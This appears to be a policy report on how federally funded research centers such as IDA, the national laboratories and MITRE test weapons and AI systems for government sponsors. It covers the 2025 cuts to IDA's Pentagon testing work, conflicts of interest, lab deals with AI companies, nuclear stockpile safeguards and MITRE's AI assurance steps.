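Hegseth had assigned the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to end the contracts. The under secretary's office is also the primary sponsor of IDA's center, which makes the under secretary responsible for IDA's long-term relationship with the department. Ending the tasks did not require revoking the center's FFRDC status, and Hegseth left it in place.

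The testing office cost about $377 million a year, and Hegseth expected cuts to save more than $300 million. The office lost 59 civilian positions, which would save less than $15 million a year even at $250,000 each. Most of the savings therefore had to come from outside spending, including the 100 to 200 contract staff mentioned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The magazine also reported that the office had spent much of its money on contracts with IDA. But IDA cannot have accounted for all of the $300 million in savings, because its entire center spent $234.6 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024.

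Reports of the office's original size differ. CBS News gave 118 civilians, while Military Times gave 94 people (82 civilians and 12 military). The best figure is in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which used the office's own records and counted 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025. Military Times counted people rather than positions, so seven vacancies would explain why its civilian figure is lower than GAO's. The figure of 118 fits neither count and is probably too high.

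The stated reasons for the cut were cost, duplication and speed. Neither GAO's published summary nor reporting by CBS News and Military Times links it to a particular test result. The case shows how quickly a customer can end a center's work, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon punished IDA for an unwelcome finding.

### What happened next

The office has regained some of its staff. It had 45 authorized civilian positions by January 2026, about half the original number. Its list of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO attributed the shorter list to several factors. Staff who oversee individual weapons told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented problems.

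The gap is largest among programs on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Some of the office's staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid certain tests.

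Outsiders can also see less now. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth to ask why.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) said in June 2025 that it had decided to reduce its workforce but had not yet dismissed anyone. CBS News could not establish how many people would lose their jobs. An undated staff profile from the institute shows about 1,200 employees. IDA still runs the center in 2026, and GAO's June letter describes it as providing analytical support to the testing office, so at least some of the work has resumed, though it is unclear how much.

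The office relied on a database of test results that IDA managed, and a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, which the Pentagon may not have expected. This gives some support to the argument that a long relationship protects a center, because IDA had become hard to do without. But the department still ended every task within weeks, despite IDA's nearly 70 years of service, and IDA's value became obvious only after the work had stopped.

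The effect on candor is harder to judge. An analyst who saw a whole portfolio cut might be more cautious about writing the next harsh report, even if no report caused the cut. People outside IDA would struggle to detect this, because a softened report on a bad weapon can look the same as an honest report on a good one.

### The Pentagon's 2026 review

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the department's research institutions, including its own laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. The review found almost 90 such institutions. It drew on more than 200 data submissions, advice from an outside panel and visits to 30 sites, including three of the FFRDCs (30 percent).

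A review of the US defense research enterprise found that the evidence did not support closing or merging institutions, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. The review called the system "fundamentally sound" and made 14 recommendations about buildings, staffing and efficiency. It also criticized the administration's workforce policies, under which the main government-run laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their staff, and described much of that loss as "indiscriminate."

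This conclusion favors the centers, and it is more convincing because the reviewers worked for the department that had made the cuts. However, they also worked for the office that supervises the centers, and they mainly studied research capacity. Their finding is useful evidence that the centers are worth keeping, but it does not settle whether a center can safely deliver bad news.

The centers still face pressure from outside the government to justify themselves. In March 2026 the Ronald Reagan Institute proposed an audit to find out whether laboratories and centers were duplicating what companies could supply. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the proposal, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* that independent experts and testing would always be necessary. An audit that followed this view might spare AI testing but lead to cuts in other work that helps a center pay for its specialists.

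### What would have protected IDA's work

Multi-year funding would probably have delayed the cut without preventing it. IDA already had a multi-year agreement, but federal contracts generally allow the government to stop work for its own convenience, so an official could still cancel the task. A guaranteed wind-down period would have been more useful. With a year of protected funding, IDA could have kept its analysts and maintained its database while Congress decided whether it agreed with Hegseth.

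**Having several sponsors** would have helped IDA more than it would have helped the analysis IDA did for the testing office. IDA's three FFRDCs spent roughly $332 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024, and the two sponsored by the Defense Department accounted for about 96 percent of it. MITRE runs six centers, and those sponsored by agencies outside the Defense Department account for about 40 percent of the six centers' spending. MITRE could therefore absorb the loss of one Pentagon customer more easily. But another sponsor would have had little reason to pay for the testing office's analysis. More customers inside the Pentagon would also have offered limited protection, since they all answer to the same secretary.

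**A duty to report to Congress** had the best chance of changing the outcome, but only if it covered IDA's analysis specifically. Federal law already requires the testing office to report to Congress every year. That may help explain why the office survived, because Hegseth aimed his cuts at functions the law did not require. The law did not require IDA's support. If a statute had required that an independent technical analysis of each major weapon be done and sent to the armed services committees, Hegseth could not have called that work non-statutory. To end it, he would have had to defy Congress or ask it to change the law.

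Such a duty still has to be enforced. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy," but by then IDA had already lost its tasks. In a review a year later, GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programs and whether the department should build its own database of test results instead of relying on IDA's. A House defense bill listed by Bill Sponsor has a section on a test and evaluation repository. A government database would protect the testing office from another stoppage like the one in 2025, but it would also make IDA easier to drop.

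## Contractor staff, pay and ties to AI companies

Nearly everyone who tests AI at an FFRDC works for a contractor rather than the federal government. A weapons scientist at Lawrence Livermore, for example, works for Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose partners include the University of California and Bechtel. The analysts who lost their Pentagon tasks in 2025 worked for a private nonprofit, so the department could end their work without dismissing any federal employees. Contractor status makes testers easier to hire, but they have narrower whistleblower protection and looser ethics rules than federal evaluators.

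### Hiring and pay

A federal agency usually has to advertise a job, rank the applicants under civil service rules and pay the person it hires on a fixed scale, but a center can approach a researcher directly and negotiate. Its staff can hold the same security clearances as federal employees. Many stay for decades, partly because a contractor that takes over a national laboratory normally keeps the existing workforce.

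The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The top of the main federal salary scale was $195,200 in 2025, so these multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000. These are rough figures from a proposal for a new Commerce Department center, not from a pay survey.

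That cap does not apply to contractors. The government reimburses a contractor employee's annual pay up to a higher limit, which was $646,000 for 2024, with narrow exceptions for specialists an agency could not otherwise get. A center could therefore legally match what an AI company pays a new PhD and offer a senior researcher about two-thirds of the industry rate.

Centers seem to pay much less than that. The Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, according to the federation. That is about $186,000 per employee, which also has to cover computers, buildings and benefits, so the average salary must be below the federal cap. Some of its AI specialists may earn far more, but contractor status probably closes only a small part of the pay gap.

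Its bigger advantages are faster hiring and more attractive work. The federation notes that many top industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries for more freedom in their research. A center could appeal to the same people if it let them choose important problems and publish the results.

Researchers from industry may also own shares in AI companies. A criminal statute generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company if they own its shares or are negotiating a job there, but it does not cover contractor staff. A center could therefore hire a former OpenAI researcher who still held OpenAI shares and assign that person to test OpenAI's models, unless its contract or its own policies prevented it. The purchasing regulation requires contractors to check for personal conflicts of interest among employees who help an agency buy something,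 for example by judging bids. That rule probably would not cover a test of a model's weapons knowledge that was not meant to inform a purchase.

The pay gap also gives testers a reason to leave. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource after access to the models. It calls for stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules that would keep evaluation from becoming a "waystation" to a job at a frontier company. The article does not count how often testers make that move, but a tester who hopes to double his or her salary at a developer has a personal reason not to antagonize it. Such moves can also do some good, since a developer that hires an experienced tester may find more faults in its own models.

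### What contractor status changes for a tester

Only the contractor can dismiss a tester. However, the sponsor can end the project, as the Pentagon did with IDA's tasks, and the government can withdraw the security clearance a tester needs for classified testing.

A federal statute protects contractor employees who report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a related violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or certain officials and managers. It does not cover disclosures to the press, although the law for federal employees can cover them when the information is not secret. The version of the contractor statute that Congress made permanent in 2016 prohibits retaliation even when a federal official requests it, unless the request is a binding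 order within the official's authority. Separate rules cover contractors who work for intelligence agencies.

These protections are poorly suited to reports of weak testing. Suppose a manager at MITRE's center drops the older ships from the test of the Navy's engine model after the Navy office complains. An analyst who reported this could argue that an engine failure might endanger sailors. If the model only summarized disability claims, the analyst would have to show gross mismanagement or a violation of law, and the manager could reply that they only disagreed about test design.

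Contractor testers have no general right to publish. National laboratories publish a great deal of science, but each paper must first pass a review for classified and other restricted information. Staff who test AI must also meet the developer's conditions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies now grant access to frontier models at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time. A tester may therefore need permission from both the sponsor and the developer to publish a result.

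Contractors may advise on agency policy, purchases and contract awards, but only federal officials may decide them. Likewise, only a government official can make the original decision to classify a type of information, though contractor staff apply the resulting guides. MITRE's center could report that the engine model misses one failure in ten and recommend against buying it, but a Navy official would decide whether that error rate was acceptable. This takes some pressure off the tester, because reporting a flaw does not by itself block a purchase, but it also lets the official buy the model against the tester's advice.

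### What the laboratories and the companies exchange

In July 2025 Anthropic made its Claude model available to the entire staff of Lawrence Livermore, about 10,000 people. According to Anthropic, the deal followed a pilot and a March event where about 3,200 employees tried the model. The uses it listed included fusion research, detecting biological threats and analyzing data from a center that responds to nuclear, chemical and biological releases. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that Livermore would later get a version approved for more sensitive unclassified data.

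Anthropic's announcement gives no price. The company separately offered each federal agency its services for $1 a year, though FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found it unclear how many had accepted.

Other developers have similar arrangements. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to give all 17 national laboratories access to its reasoning models, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI brings its large language models to Energy’s national labs* (2025). Many of the newer deals belong to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the organizations that signed memorandums of understanding. By July 2026 the program had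 more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026).

The most detailed terms are in two company announcements from that month, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) and Google's *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026). Reuters (2025) gives only a general description for Microsoft, and the department's list doesn't include what xAI will supply.

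| Company | What it provides | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for all Livermore staff; an offer of Claude and company engineers to Energy Department researchers | No price in the announcements |
| OpenAI | $4 million of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities; $3 million of model use for two research campaigns | Researchers can also get up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million |
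| Google | $40 million in AI use and cloud credits; Gemini for tens of thousands of laboratory staff | The Gemini offer lasts one year |
| Microsoft | Cloud infrastructure and AI tools | Memorandum of understanding |
| xAI | Not specified | Memorandum of understanding |

The dollar values are the companies' own. If they reflect list prices, the credits cost the companies less to provide than the totals suggest.

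In return, the companies get expert advice that would be hard to buy. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event at nine laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried its models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for future development. Anthropic also plans to improve its tools using what it learns from the department's researchers. The companies may benefit even more from data, because government researchers and private partners will train models on proprietary federal datasets under the Genesis Mission, according to *White House Orders AI for Science*. The discounts may also win customers, because a laboratory that has built a year's work around Gemini will find it harder to stop using it when the free period ends.

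Some ties are hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Palantir, so FedScoop warned that a government list of AI uses could name one of those firms without mentioning Claude. The lists also leave out most research uses, though research is much of a laboratory's work. NNSA (2026) set up a classified cloud with Amazon Web Services in June. A laboratory that disclosed only its direct contracts with AI developers could therefore omit an important commercial relationship.

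### The 2026 order to stop using Claude

A political dispute interrupted the laboratories' use of Claude in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that Claude was available at Livermore and in use or on trial at Lawrence Berkeley. FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was piloting it for coding. A few days after the order, Buntz found in *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using it.

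NNSA, which oversees Livermore, told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. MeriTalk reported that her ruling also covered the Energy Department's order to end its use of Anthropic products, and that a related case in Washington was still pending.

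The episode suggests that a laboratory's ties to its government sponsor can push its testers to be critical of a vendor, even when its ties to the vendor encourage leniency. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. NNSA had earlier worked with the company on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions. During the review, a laboratory report that praised Claude's safeguards would have been awkward for the sponsor, while a critical one would have supported the president's position. In early 2026 the sponsor had more power than the vendor because it could stop the work altogether.

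The ban also gave some indication of how hard models are to replace. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers had switched easily from Claude to OpenAI's and Google's coding tools. He had an obvious reason to make compliance sound easy, but his claim is plausible because coding assistants do similar jobs. NASA had two chatbots built on Claude and no clear replacement for either. Laboratories that use several developers' models for the same work have less reason to protect any one of them.

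### Does daily use help or compromise a tester?

A scientist who has used a model for a year to analyze simulations knows where it tends to make mistakes and how small changes in a request alter its answers. The scientist can use that knowledge to write much more realistic tests than a set of textbook questions. Commercial ties can also give laboratories earlier access. OpenAI has promised to let "trusted" laboratory leaders see selected models early so that they can prepare evaluations and ordinary uses.

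This benefit has limits. A physicist who asks Claude to fix code all day learns little about getting around its safeguards, which takes dedicated practice. OpenAI also decides which leaders and models qualify for early access. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements that commit companies to several years of funding and model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

If a laboratory depends on an AI company's model, avoiding disruption is a stronger motive for suppressing a bad test result than saving money. Once thousands of employees have built the model into their daily work, a bad result could force the laboratory to restrict it. The three NNSA laboratories spend roughly $10 billion a year in federal research funds, while OpenAI's Codex offer comes to about $2,000 per researcher. A laboratory director would be unlikely to suppress a serious finding to save that much.

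The sponsor also has a stake in good results. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page promotes the Genesis Mission as a way to win a global race in AI and lists adversarial testing of AI models among the department's tasks. An agency can reasonably do both, since it needs to know whether the tools it promotes are safe. But a finding that one of the program's main partners had supplied an unsafe model would also reflect badly on the program.

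How much this matters depends on the test. If Livermore found that Claude gave dangerous answers about nuclear weapons, Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards and the laboratory's physicists could go on using the model to write code, so the laboratory would have little reason to hide the result. If the laboratory found that Claude exposed confidential documents to the wrong users, the result would cast doubt on its own deployment of Claude to 10,000 people. A laboratory without a large Claude deployment would be a better choice for that test.

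### Separating the people who use a model from those who test it

Completely separating users from testers would be impractical at Livermore, because the testers are among the employees who can use Claude. A narrower separation would still help. Livermore could exclude people who negotiate with Anthropic, or whose projects rely on Anthropic's engineers, from any test of the company's models. It could also have the testers report to a manager who had no part in choosing Claude.

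Anthropic's announcement of the Livermore deal mentions audit logs, encryption and role-based access limits, which protect data. It does not mention any separation between the staff who use Claude and those who might test it.

Los Alamos needs such a separation at least as much. OpenAI's models run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which the three NNSA laboratories share, and Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI to evaluate how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories. OpenAI describes expert oversight and careful study design for those evaluations, but does not say in either of its two announcements whether the people who run the Venado partnership have any influence over the tests.

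## How candid sponsored centers have been outside AI

FFRDCs have tested AI models for only a few years, so there is little record of how they handle bad results. They have evaluated nuclear weapons and military aircraft for much longer. That older record includes a yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile, IDA's work on weapons that failed their tests, a scandal at IDA over the F-22 fighter, and another at Sandia over the laboratory's own contract.

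### The yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and needed another way to find out whether its weapons still worked. President Clinton ordered an annual assessment in 1995, and Congress later wrote it into law. The directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia must each assess the weapons their laboratory is responsible for. The most unwelcome conclusion would be that only a nuclear test could resolve a doubt about a weapon. A director who reached it would be telling NNSA, which funds the laboratory, that NNSA's program for maintaining the weapons had fallen short.

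GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the process, which took about 14 months. Staff take apart and test randomly chosen weapons. Designers simulate the explosion on computers and check their models against data from the old underground tests. For each critical factor, they estimate a margin (the distance from the point of failure) and the uncertainty in that estimate. For example, if a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the designers expect 130, the margin is 30. If the estimate could be wrong by 10, the weapon is probably fine, but if it could be wrong by 40, the designers cannot rule out a failure.

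The staff then write a technical report on each type of weapon. Each report goes through three to five drafts, and officials from the other laboratories, the military and NNSA comment on them. The sponsor can therefore press for changes at this stage.

Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so each can check the other's work. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the head of NNSA may, but need not, set up a "dual validation team" of experts from the design laboratory not in charge of a given warhead. The team has access to all the data from weapons inspections and underground tests, and does its own calculations and experiments.

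Each laboratory director must appoint at least one red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessments. GAO found that red team members could interview employees without telling management first, and that some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments or gather data. They also report to the director of the laboratory they are criticizing. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the findings, while the other two laboratories shared them more widely.

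The director then writes a separate report, due by December 1, to the Energy Secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments. In it, the director must state whether a nuclear test is necessary, summarize and discuss the red team's findings, and identify anything that made an accurate judgment harder. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would use the weapons in a war, reports separately with advice from his own technical group.

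The two secretaries must send every report to the president "without change" by February 1, though they may attach comments. The president has until March 15 to forward the reports to Congress. If the president does not, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30.

The directors also have unusual legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, nobody may punish or constrain a director for giving professional views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. Congress enacted the first version in 1997. Until 2013, the law restrained only the president's representatives, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

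### What the directors have reported

Some evidence suggests that the directors use this freedom. In the 2005 assessment, the heads of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors disagreed with the commander about the long-term need for nuclear tests. GAO found that the summary sent up in March 2006 highlighted both disputes, although officials who wanted a reassuring package would have had good reason to play them down.

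The disputes are weaker evidence of candor than they seem. A director who calls the laboratory's tools inadequate may be telling the truth, asking for a new supercomputer, or both. NNSA recognized this temptation and told the laboratories not to use their technical reports to promote particular upgrades or facilities. A director would need more courage to report that a weapon could not be trusted. Outsiders cannot tell whether any director has held back such a finding, because by law the package goes to the president and Congress only in classified form.

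The nuclear weapons program keeps a formal record of faults. A later report by GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 90 "exceptions and limitations" on nuclear weapons, including 30 safety exceptions. Officials said that none was serious enough to warrant removing a weapon from the stockpile. The count shows that people in the program write down problems and that GAO can publish at least the totals, but not whether the officials were right about how serious the problems were.

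The legal protection covers directors but not their staff. In 2014 Los Alamos dismissed James Doyle, an analyst who had published an article critical of nuclear arms. He told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that officials had misused classification rules to censor the article and retaliate against him. This is only his account, as the laboratory did not respond to interview requests. His article also concerned policy rather than the condition of a weapon. Even so, directors depend on analysts to report problems, and an analyst who had watched a colleague lose his job might hesitate to do so.

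### IDA and weapons that failed their tests

IDA spent decades helping the Pentagon's operational testing office, which must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether a major weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Suitable" roughly means that troops can keep it working in the field, so a weapon that hits every target can still be unsuitable if it breaks down every few hours.

Between 1984 and 2006, 136 systems went through operational testing, and evaluators judged 36 of them (about 26 percent) unsuitable, according to *Cost of Unsuitability* by Lo, Balaban and colleagues. In October 2006, the testing office asked IDA to work out what these failures cost and how much of that cost the Pentagon could have avoided. IDA was therefore helping the office argue that weapons programs should fix such problems earlier, an argument that a program manager trying to keep to a schedule might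 not welcome.

IDA's analysts could get close to a program, as one did with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Arthur Rex Rivolo was IDA's principal analyst for the Osprey from 1992 to 2009, in support of the testing office, which was long enough to remember what officials had promised at the start. *Testimony of Arthur Rex Rivolo before the House of Representatives* (Rivolo, 2009) describes how he analyzed flight-test and engineering data, attended test-planning meetings and flew aboard the aircraft as an observer.

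Rivolo gave that testimony in June 2009, three months after he left the role, at a congressional hearing that examined the Osprey's reliability and maintenance. GAO (2009) had just recommended that the Pentagon study alternatives to the aircraft, and the Pentagon had refused. The Pentagon was free to continue the program despite such criticism, and the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (2009) lists a budget request for 35 more Ospreys in the following fiscal year.

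IDA's role in the testing office's verdicts is good evidence that a sponsored center can work on critical reports for many years and keep its contract. It is weaker evidence of whether a center will criticize its own customer, because the pressure came from the military services and manufacturers, not from the office paying for the analysis. That office existed to find faults, so IDA could please it by criticizing a weapon. The arrangement lasted until 2025, when officials above the office ended IDA's tasks.

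It is also hard to tell how much IDA contributed to any one verdict, because DOT&E issues its reports under its own director's name. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), for example, carries the name of Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties.

### IDA's president and the F-22

On December 20, 2005, the Pentagon decided to buy 60 F-22 fighters under a single three-year contract. The law allows such a contract only if it meets six conditions, including "substantial savings" compared with buying the aircraft a year at a time. Five weeks later the Pentagon asked IDA to estimate the savings. The Air Force would normally have done this itself, but time was short and IDA had recently studied the aircraft's costs.

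IDA delivered its analysis to the congressional defense committees on May 15, 2006. The next day the Air Force sent Congress its case for the contract, relying entirely on IDA's work to show substantial savings, which were later estimated at about $225 million. A finding of no savings would have undermined a decision already in the president's budget.

IDA researcher Richard Nelson said the review had found the Air Force's estimate of the savings too high, according to *Stepping Down Anyway* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force still got the finding it needed.

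In July 2006 the Washington Post reported that IDA's president, retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also a director of EDO, a company that made missile launchers for the F-22. *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, by the watchdog group POGO, put his holdings in EDO at 31,787 shares and stock options. Three senior senators asked for an investigation.

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had broken IDA's conflict-of-interest rules. He should have stepped aside from all work on the F-22 that could affect EDO or Tyco, another supplier on whose board he sat. Instead he joined a senior review group for IDA's earlier estimate of the aircraft's costs. He also signed the task order for the savings study, received progress reports and read the finished version.

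The investigators also concluded that Blair had not changed either study. Six IDA analysts who worked on both said that he gave them no direction and that the savings in the final report matched their working papers. Their account is fairly convincing because all six agreed, though they were vouching for their own work. EDO's stake was small, since its F-22 contract brought in less than 3 percent of its sales in 2005.

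The more troubling finding is that the conflict easily got past IDA even though Blair listed both board seats on his disclosure form every year. IDA's general counsel sent a summary of the forms to the chairman of the board and to IDA's president, who was Blair himself. When he became president, he and the search committee agreed that he would step aside from studies involving EDO. He did so in December 2005 for a study of equipment to jam roadside bombs. On the F-22, he decided that EDO's role was too minor to matter and consulted nobody at IDA.

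Blair left EDO's board in July 2006, gave up his shares and options in August and resigned from IDA in September. The inspector general found that IDA's oversight had been too weak to catch the problem. He made no recommendations, though he noted that IDA was taking steps to strengthen its ethics program.

### Sandia's campaign for its own contract

Sandia Corporation, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, ran Sandia National Laboratories under a contract then worth about $2.4 billion a year and due to expire in 2012. By March 2009 the laboratory had formed a team to win an extension without competition, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014). The laboratory wanted seven more years, with the possibility of another 12.

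The team drew up a "Contact Plan" of people who might sway Energy Secretary Steven Chu. Sandia and Lockheed officials met the head of NNSA and at least one member of New Mexico's congressional delegation. The laboratory's consultants included the firm of Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress. Notes of a meeting with the firm record advice that Lockheed should lobby Congress aggressively "but keep a low profile." If the Energy Department opened the contract to competition anyway, the team planned to try to influence the criteria for judging bids.

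Sandia argued that it was giving officials information they needed to make an informed decision, and that any contractor hoping to keep a long relationship would do the same. This argument has some merit, because the rules let a contractor provide necessary information before a competition begins. But the inspector general found that the laboratory had gone much further and used federal money to do it. Sandia's own lawyer had warned in 2004 that neither the laboratory nor NNSA could tolerate "even the suspicion" of such spending on a competition. A Sandia official wrote in 2010 that the laboratory had used operating money the same way to secure its extensions in 1998 and 2003.

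Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). The settlement covered alleged conduct between 2008 and 2012, and Sandia did not admit liability. By then the Energy Department had extended the contract several times for shorter periods without competition while it prepared for an open competition.

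The case concerned lobbying, and nobody accused Sandia of altering a technical finding. It matters for candor because in each year of the campaign, Sandia's director also had to send the Energy Secretary a frank assessment of the nuclear stockpile. The law protected the director from punishment for that report, but the laboratory's managers still had reason to want the secretary's goodwill.

### Which safeguards mattered

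A second laboratory looks like the most valuable safeguard. If Los Alamos overestimates a warhead's margin, physicists at Livermore can repeat the calculation and find the mistake, whether it came from pressure or an honest error. The F-22 study had no such check. IDA's analysts had about four months and said they could not have finished without the data and models from their earlier cost study, so another organization would have struggled to produce its own estimate in time.

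Named signatories do much more for candor when the law also protects them. A director who signs a stockpile report cannot blame a committee if the report proves wrong, and a secretary who dislikes the report cannot edit it. By contrast, Blair's signature on the task order for the F-22 savings study did not lead him or anyone else at IDA to question his role.

Reporting to Congress has had mixed results. The F-22 study went to Congress, which did not prevent Blair's conflict of interest but gave senators a reason to demand an investigation once the press exposed it. The Sandia campaign targeted members of Congress, and New Mexico's delegation had local reasons to care who ran the laboratory. Reporting to Congress seems to work better when the law specifies what Congress receives and when.

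In both scandals, the people with something to gain decided for themselves whether their conduct was acceptable, and it took outsiders to challenge them. Reporters, a watchdog group and senators did so in Blair's case, and NNSA's local field office and an inspector general did so in Sandia's.

These cases can suggest which safeguards to try, but they cannot show how often centers are candid. They are public because someone investigated or wrote about them, and a report that an analyst quietly softened would leave no such record. The stockpile assessment also combines all of these safeguards with expertise that the government could hardly replace, so no one can tell which contributes most to its candor. Both scandals involved senior managers, so they are weak evidence about the honesty of ordinary analysts.

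AI testing has some of these safeguards in one area. A named official must report to Congress on any AI-enabled weapon that falls under the operational testing office. The general FFRDC rules do not require MITRE's center, when it tests the disability-claims model, to name the person responsible for the conclusion, have another center repeat the test or send the result to anyone beyond its sponsor.

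An agency could add the first and last of these through its own contract. A repeat test would be harder to arrange for a frontier model than for a warhead. The government owns its warheads and can give a second laboratory all the data, but a second test of a model would need the developer's consent.

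## How MITRE tests AI systems for agencies

MITRE has published its process for checking AI systems and several of its tests, but very little about how particular products performed. If the Department of Veterans Affairs asked MITRE to test the disability-claims model, its staff could follow that published process.

### Six centers and a shared staff

MITRE says it has about 10,000 employees. It operates six FFRDCs, but its corporate profile also lists independent research, public-private partnerships and a technology foundation (MITRE, 2026), so some of its work falls outside the centers.

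Besides the centers that would handle the claims model and the Navy's engine model, MITRE runs the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, which has built an AI benchmark with its sponsor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MITRE also runs the National Cybersecurity FFRDC for NIST. According to MITRE, NIST has renewed that contract through 2029. The center's stated job is cybersecurity and privacy, not frontier models, though NIST also houses CAISI. MITRE's other two centers serve the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services.

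In 2024 MITRE had more than 800 AI engineers and data scientists working with agencies across the government. A small sponsor can therefore draw on far more expertise than it could hire. But a conflict of interest in one part of MITRE can affect work in another.

### The assurance process, step by step

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) divides MITRE's process into four steps. Each step adds to an assurance plan, a document that stays with the system for as long as anyone uses it.

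| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The agency's problem, the proposed system, its users and the agency's AI policies | A schedule, the names of those who approve each task, and testable requirements |
| Characterize and prioritize risks | The requirements, the system's design and expert judgment | A ranked list of risks |
| Evaluate risks | The ranked list and a test plan | Measurements of how likely and how harmful each risk is |
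| Manage risks | The measurements and the agency's tolerance for risk | Safeguards, monitoring rules and a record of the risk that remains |

For the claims model, discovery would mean following a claim from the scanned file to the summary to the caseworker's decision and asking what could go wrong at each point. One requirement might be that a summary mentions every medical opinion in the file. Robbins and colleagues want requirements that someone can test, and a tester can check this one by counting the opinions, unlike a requirement that "summaries should be fair." The plan also names who approves each result, so this is the time to decide whether the official who championed the model should approve its test.

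The testers then estimate how severe and how likely each risk is. A missing medical opinion could deprive a veteran of a benefit, so it would rank high even if it were rare, and well above clumsy wording that appeared in every summary. MITRE gives more weight to the agency's mission than ordinary risk management does. This is useful for testing commercial models, because a developer may know how often its model invents facts in general but not how often it overlooks a back injury in a scanned file.

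The center tests the model alone, the complete system, and the system as people use it. Suppose it runs the model on 500 closed claims and finds that 20 summaries leave out an important medical opinion, an error rate of 4 percent. It then gives the summaries to caseworkers, who notice 5 of the 20 omissions. The other 15, or 3 percent of all the claims, would affect decisions. The center would not have learned how few omissions caseworkers catch by testing only the model.

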